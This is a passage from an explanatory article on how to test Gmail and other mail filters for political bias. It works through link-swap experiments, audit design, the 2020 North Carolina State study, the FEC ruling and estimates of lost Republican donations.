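| youtu.be | Inbox | Spam, with a warning |
| youtube.com | Inbox | Inbox |

Google owns YouTube, so it had no reason to be hostile to these links. In this test, the short domain and the tracking triggered the warning together, but neither did alone. If Loops had compared only tracked youtu.be links with tracked google.com links, it would have blamed the domain alone. Kaczmarek doesn't report how many emails Loops sent for each combination, and some users said the short link caused trouble even without tracking.

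Campaigns also track clicks, so a fair comparison of WinRed and ActBlue needs the same tracking on both links, or none.

### Whether the treatment is a mistake

The correct label for a fundraising email depends partly on who receives it. The same message is ham for a donor who signed up and spam for someone whose address the campaign bought. A link swap keeps the recipient the same, so it can show that Gmail treats two emails differently, but not which one it misclassifies. If the recipient never signed up for either, Gmail's mistake may be letting the ActBlue email into the inbox.

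A danger warning also has to meet a different standard from a spam label, because mail can be unsolicited without being dangerous. SURBL lists domains for unsolicited mail as well as for phishing and malware. If Gmail based a danger warning on a listing for unsolicited mail, the warning was misleading even if SURBL was right to list the domain. The phishing history mentioned in the 2026 warning would better justify that wording, if it was accurate.

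Edit tests cannot determine how much unaccountable power a few companies should have over political communication. The Washington Examiner says the argument that filters respond to senders' behaviour leaves this question open, though it calls that argument the strongest reply to conservative complaints.

### Designing a better audit

A better audit would test more links than WinRed and ActBlue. It could add a charity's donation page, a smaller fundraising platform from each party, a non-political domain on a blocklist, and a version of the email with no link. The charity page would show whether Gmail penalizes donation links in general. The smaller platforms would help separate the effect of party from the effect of reputation, especially if the auditor could find a Republican one with a clean record and a Democratic one with a poor record. Every link should go straight to its destination,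 not through a Google Doc.

The auditor also needs many receiving accounts, because Gmail takes users' behaviour into account. New accounts are easy to keep alike, but they differ from the accounts of real donors, so a good audit would include both kinds. Each account should receive every link from the same sender, on different days and in random order. Nobody should open, move or report the emails until a script has recorded the result, since those actions could affect how Gmail treats the next email. The script should record separately whether Gmail rejected the email, whether it put it in the inbox or the spam folder, and whether it showed a warning.

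Fresh sending domains keep a campaign's past behaviour out of the comparison, but Spamhaus warns that a domain without a history starts with a poor reputation. The email company Salesforge reports that since mid-2026, SURBL has listed many correctly configured domains with little or no sending history. Gmail no longer uses that list, but it may penalise new domains for other reasons. If nearly every email from a new domain goes to spam, changing the link can't make much difference. The auditor should therefore send some emails without links first, and keep only the domains whose emails reach the inbox. The linked sites should be well established for the same reason.

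Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, Gmail can treat two identical emails differently, because its records change from hour to hour. Sending the WinRed version twice measures this variation. The difference between WinRed and ActBlue has to be larger than that before it can be attributed to the links.

Using many sending domains matters as much as using many accounts, because Gmail's opinion of one sender affects all of that sender's emails. Suppose an audit uses 200 accounts and 20 sending domains, with 10 accounts per domain. In invented results, Gmail flags only the WinRed email in 25% of accounts and only the ActBlue email in 5%. The difference is 20 percentage points, and if all accounts were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 7 points either way. To correct for shared senders, the auditor multiplies this margin by

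√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of accounts per sending domain and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the margin grows to almost 10 points. Spreading the same 200 accounts over 40 domains reduces it to about 8.

To investigate the cause, the auditor should check every linked domain against the main blocklists each time she sends an email. If a blocklist adds or removes a domain during the audit, she can compare the results before and after the change. She can use domains whose status didn't change to check whether Gmail became stricter or more lenient overall. This comparison would have been possible around 20 August 2025 if someone had already been sending test emails.

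*Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a new Google programme that an audit of political mail must also allow for. Since 8 September 2026, candidates, parties and political action committees have been able to register their sending domains to bypass Gmail's spam filter more easily. To qualify, they must keep the share of emails that users mark as spam below 0.3%. Results from an unregistered domain may therefore not apply to a registered campaign, even if both send the same link. An auditor would need campaigns from both parties to send the test emails from their registered domains, with each campaign using both WinRed and ActBlue links.

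## Observational studies of mail filters in use

In an observational study, researchers collect emails that real organizations ordinarily send, without editing them, then record which folder each one reaches and compare groups of senders. Such a study can cover far more mail than an experiment with a few pairs of test messages, but the groups usually differ in many ways besides their links.

The Markup (2020), a news organization that investigates technology, subscribed one new Gmail address to more than 200 political groups. Over four months, 171 of them sent it 5,134 emails. Gmail put 40% in the spam folder, 50% under the promotions tab, and about 10% in the primary inbox. Because The Markup used only one account, it could not tell how much these figures depended on that account.

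### The North Carolina State study of the 2020 election

Four computer scientists at North Carolina State University ran a much larger study, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). They created 34 accounts each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed every account to the mailing lists of 126 Democratic and 110 Republican candidates for president, Senate and House. The accounts received 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

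The researchers gave the invented account holders different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, none of which affected the filtering. In 22 accounts per service, they never opened or moved an email. Those accounts gave the main result:

| Service | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59 points, against Republicans |
| Outlook | 95.8% | 75.4% | 20 points, against Democrats |
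| Yahoo | Not reported | Not reported | 14 points, against Democrats |

The same campaigns sent email to accounts on all three services, yet Gmail marked a larger share of Republican email as spam, while the other two marked a larger share of Democratic email. If one party had simply sent worse email, all three filters would probably have marked more of that party's email as spam. The gap must also depend on how each filter works and on its records of the senders.

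Which service was the most lopsided depends on the measure. Gmail's gap between the parties was about three times Outlook's in percentage points, but Outlook's was larger as a ratio. On Outlook, 24.6% of Republican emails and 4.2% of Democratic ones stayed out of the spam folder, a ratio of nearly six to one. Gmail favoured Democratic emails by less than three to one.

Several press accounts got the study wrong. Fortune (2022) gave Gmail's spam rates as roughly 10% and 77%, which are the upper limits in the paper's introduction, not the averages. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported that Gmail was "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam, when it was about eight times as likely. This mistake is easy to make because the paper describes the gap in percentage points as "59.3% more". Krebs on Security attributed the study to "political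 consultants" and called it debunked, although the main dispute is about what the counts mean, not their accuracy.

### Matching similar emails

Republican and Democratic emails differ in length, subject and style, and any of these might explain the gap. Iqbal and colleagues could not control what the campaigns sent, so they used propensity score matching to find similar emails from the two parties.

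For Gmail, the propensity score of an email with properties x is

e(x) = P(the sender is Republican | x)

Iqbal and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate each email's propensity score from its properties, x. They then paired each Republican email with the Democratic email whose score was closest, and discarded Republican emails that had no close match. If party made no difference apart from the properties in x, Gmail should have sent about equal shares of the two matched groups to spam.

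The researchers matched Republican and Democratic emails in seven ways. One used ten properties of an email's form, including its length, its readability, the number of images and two counts of links. The other six used how often words from different groups of topics, such as fundraising or voting, appeared. Gmail's gap between the parties stayed above 40 points in every comparison. It shrank most when emails were matched on campaign events and on political issues, by about 17 and 16 points. Gmail had sent nearly all Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left" to spam, and there were few Democratic emails on those subjects to match them with.

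The number of links is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. An edit test would give stronger evidence, because matching makes the groups similar only on average. A short email with many links can have the same score as a long one with few, and be paired with it.

A bigger problem is that Iqbal and colleagues didn't match the emails on where the links led. This was hardly possible, because a domain that only one party uses has no counterpart in the other party's mail. Suppose a filter ignores party but marks as spam 70% of emails that link to one donation platform and 8% of those that link to another. If 95% of each party's emails link to its own platform and the rest link to the other, the filter marks 67% of one party's emails as spam and 11% of the other's. These invented figures are close to the real ones for Gmail, and matching on the number of links wouldn't reduce the gap.

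The matching also did not account for which companies delivered the emails. For each party, four marketing firms sent over 80% of the emails, but only Amazon SES and Mailgun were among the four for both. Iqbal and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that a filter would penalize emails for coming from such large firms. They could have checked by comparing only the emails sent through Amazon SES or Mailgun, and someone else still could, because their data is public.

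### How the filters responded to users

Iqbal and colleagues used the remaining 12 accounts per service to study the effect of user actions, with four accounts for each action. Reading every email made almost no difference on any service. Moving emails between folders, which they did five times at five-day intervals, had a large effect on Gmail:

| Action | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
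|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moving all inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moving all spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

On Outlook, moving emails out of the spam folder lowered the spam rate by only 5 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans.

A Gmail user who wants Republican emails can therefore get nearly all of them, but only by looking in the spam folder first, which few people do. The results also suggest that the original gap may have arisen because other people had marked more Republican emails as spam and Gmail applied their judgement to the new accounts. Iqbal and colleagues mention this possibility but had no data on other users' complaints.

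The volume of mail may also have contributed. In weeks when a party sent more emails, Gmail sent a larger share of them to spam, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both parties. The Republican spam rate rose steadily as the election approached, while the Democratic rate stayed below 15%.

### The missing reasons for the gap

In April 2022, the Republican National Committee and two other party committees used the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). They argued that Google had made an illegal contribution to Joe Biden's campaign by filtering Republican emails. The commissioners rejected the complaint 6–0, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991*, the public record of the case.

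The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) points out that the study suggested "only a correlation" and made no findings about why Gmail treated the parties differently. It adds that Google hadn't specifically explained the difference either. The Commission could decide the case without an explanation because the legal question was whether Google filtered mail to influence an election. It accepted that Google had commercial reasons for its filter.

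Google objected that the researchers had used only 34 Gmail accounts, when Gmail has 1.5 billion users. This is a weak objection to the main result, because the 22 untouched accounts gave very similar results and a thousand more would have received the same emails from the same campaigns. The researchers would have needed more independent senders to make the estimate more reliable.

In its reply to the complaint, Google (2022) also criticized the study for leaving out the senders' IP addresses and domains, and whether bulk senders were authenticated. Authentication probably doesn't explain the study's results, since none of the emails failed SPF or DKIM, two standard checks on where a message comes from. The objection about domains is more serious, because a filter can mark mail as spam based on the sender's past behaviour. Google also said that users' spam reports are key to its filtering,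 and only Google has those records.

Outsiders have had little chance to see such records. The FEC closed its case without an investigation. A judge dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit, which later ended in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2026, according to ewerickson's opinion newsletter *This is Disrespectful and Not Working*. Such dismissals usually come before the two sides must exchange internal documents. The rulings therefore do not establish how often users complained about each party's emails or what Gmail had on record about the parties' domains.

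### The Inbox.GOP report of March 2026

Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026) describes a newer count of more than 12,000 political emails sent to Gmail over 90 days. About 64% of the Democratic emails reached the inbox, compared with 46% of the Republican ones. Inbox.GOP, which produced the count, has a stake in the result. Four days after announcing the report, it publicized the previously mentioned Gmail warning about a WinRed page and called on email services to "white-label" links, apparently meaning to exempt them from such warnings.

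The number of emails makes the 18-point gap look more precise than it is. If half of them came from each party and each email were independent, the 95% margin of error would be under 2 points. But a filter tends to treat emails from the same campaign alike. Suppose 120 campaigns sent 100 emails each, and results within a campaign had a correlation of 0.3. The margin would then grow by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 5.5, to almost 10 points. The gap would still be statistically significant, but its 95% interval would run from about 8 to 28 points.

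Inbox.GOP also claims that recipients engaged equally with both parties' emails. If so, differences in users' interest are less likely to explain the gap. However, people seldom open emails in the spam folder, so the filter affects engagement. A fair comparison would count only emails that reached the inbox and include complaints as well as opens and clicks.

If the report's 90 days ended shortly before its publication on 13 March, they began in December 2025. Google had reportedly stopped using SURBL's blocklist three months earlier, so the list couldn't have caused this gap.

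### Ellis and Powell's estimate of lost donations

Cameron Ellis of the University of Iowa and Lars Powell of the University of Alabama studied the effect of filtering on donations. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, an article for the New York Post, describes their study, which appeared on 7 July 2026. They used data on inbox placement to identify two periods of heavy filtering in 2025, and compared first-time donations through WinRed in those periods with normal levels:

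| Period | Email services affected | Fall in first-time donations |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Outlook | 83% |
| 30 June to 15 September | Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo | 75% |

Ellis and Powell estimate that 142,126 first-time donations went missing in the two periods together. Dividing that number by the falls of 83% and 75% puts the expected total between about 171,000 and 190,000, of which only 29,000 to 47,000 arrived.

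They value the missing donations at $117 million, based on FEC data. That is about $820 per donor, which seems high for a first gift in response to an email, and may include money that the same people would have given later. At $100 per donor, the loss would be $14 million.

### What a before-and-after comparison assumes

The estimate assumes that donations would have stayed at their normal level without the filtering. But donations rise and fall with elections, news and fundraising deadlines, and 2025 was the year after a presidential election. If donations that summer would have been 20% lower than assumed even without the filtering, the fall would be 69% instead of 75%, and more than a quarter of the donations counted as missing would not have been made anyway.

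Donations through ActBlue provide one check. A summer lull or a weak economy should affect both platforms, so researchers can subtract the change at ActBlue from the change at WinRed. The result still includes the effect of anything that discouraged only Republican donors, and there are signs of such a trend. According to Politico figures cited in a newsletter by ewerickson, about 1.5 million people had given through WinRed so far in the 2026 election cycle, down from 2.2 million at the same point in 2022, while ActBlue grew from 4.9 million donors to about 6.6 million. In the newsletter, ewerickson blames Republican consultants for wearing donors out with constant emails and texts.

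Fatigue is a poor explanation for what happened in the summer of 2025, because a decline over four years can't easily explain donations that fell by three-quarters and then recovered. The filtering can't explain most of WinRed's decline either. Even if each of the 142,126 missing donations would have come from a different person who never gave at all, those people would make up only about a fifth of the 700,000 missing donors.

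The period from February to April allows a better check, because only Outlook was filtering heavily. Gmail and Yahoo users were on the same campaigns' lists in the same weeks. The effect of filtering is then

1 − (O₁ / O₀) / (G₁ / G₀)

where O is the number of first-time donations from Outlook users, G is the number from Gmail and Yahoo users, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for normal weeks and weeks with filtering. In invented numbers, weekly donations fall from 1,000 to 170 among Outlook users and from 5,000 to 4,500 among the others. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.17 / 0.9, or 81%. In the summer, all three services were filtering heavily, so none of them can serve as the comparison. Researchers would need donors with other addresses, such as those at small providers.

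A missing donation also doesn't prove that a filter made a mistake. Some first-time donors may never have asked for the emails, and users expect a filter to catch unsolicited email.

Google disputes the study's methodology, according to Blaze Media's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026). This opinion piece criticizes Google but concedes that the study doesn't establish political bias as the cause. It also attributes the whole $117 million to Gmail, although the first of the two periods involved only Outlook.

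### Why a blocklist change is more informative than a party gap

Republican and Democratic emails differ in their senders, mailing lists, wording and links, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these. When a filter stops using a blocklist, one input changes on a known date, while the same campaigns keep sending similar emails with the same links. If emails start reaching the inbox immediately afterwards, the blocklist is a likely cause. Dropping a blocklist changes only part of a domain's record, whereas swapping the link, as in the paired emails, changes both the domain and its record.

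Ellis and Powell found that inbox placement returned to normal after Google stopped using SURBL's list, a change Barrabi dates to 15 September 2025. This fits Google's statement that the listing contributed to the warnings. But Google's decision can't explain a recovery on Outlook or Yahoo, which run their own filters. SURBL had removed WinRed from its list on 20 August, 26 days earlier, so if Gmail was using an up-to-date copy, the listing should have stopped affecting WinRed then.

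Weekly figures for each service would help to separate the possible explanations:

| Main cause of the filtering | From 20 August to 15 September | After 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| SURBL's listing of WinRed | Recovery on every service that used the list | No further change |
| An outdated copy of the list at Gmail, or other listed domains in the same emails | Gmail stays low | Gmail recovers |
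| User complaints or other records about WinRed | No recovery on that date | No recovery on that date |

A single figure for the whole period from 30 June to 15 September can't distinguish these patterns. Targeted Victory complained to Google on 30 June, so the filtering must have begun earlier. If the "normal" level includes weeks when the filtering had already begun, the true fall was larger than 75%.

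Publicity could also have helped the recovery. The New York Post's article in August and the FTC's letter two weeks later may have led supporters to search their spam folders and move WinRed emails to the inbox. Gmail responded strongly to such corrections in 2020. A sudden recovery on the day of a blocklist change would suggest that the list was responsible, while a gradual recovery over several weeks would fit user corrections better.

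### Comparing filters that keep changing

Comparing the studies of 2020, 2025 and 2026 also means comparing different versions of Gmail. In August 2022, the FEC allowed Google to run a pilot programme in which emails from registered political committees would initially bypass the usual spam filter. According to ewerickson, the Republican National Committee never used it. If more Democratic than Republican committees joined, the programme would have widened the gap between the parties.

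The Verified Sender Program, which replaced the usual treatment for registered campaigns on 8 September 2026, creates a similar difficulty. According to The Daily Wire, it is unclear whether the change will favour one party. Researchers could compare Gmail's treatment of campaign emails before and after that date, but campaigns choose whether to register, and those with few complaints qualify more easily. The programme also began eight weeks before the midterm elections, when campaigns send more email, and in 2020 Gmail sent a larger share of campaign email to spam in busy weeks. A useful study would record when each campaign registered and compare it with similar unregistered campaigns in the same weeks.
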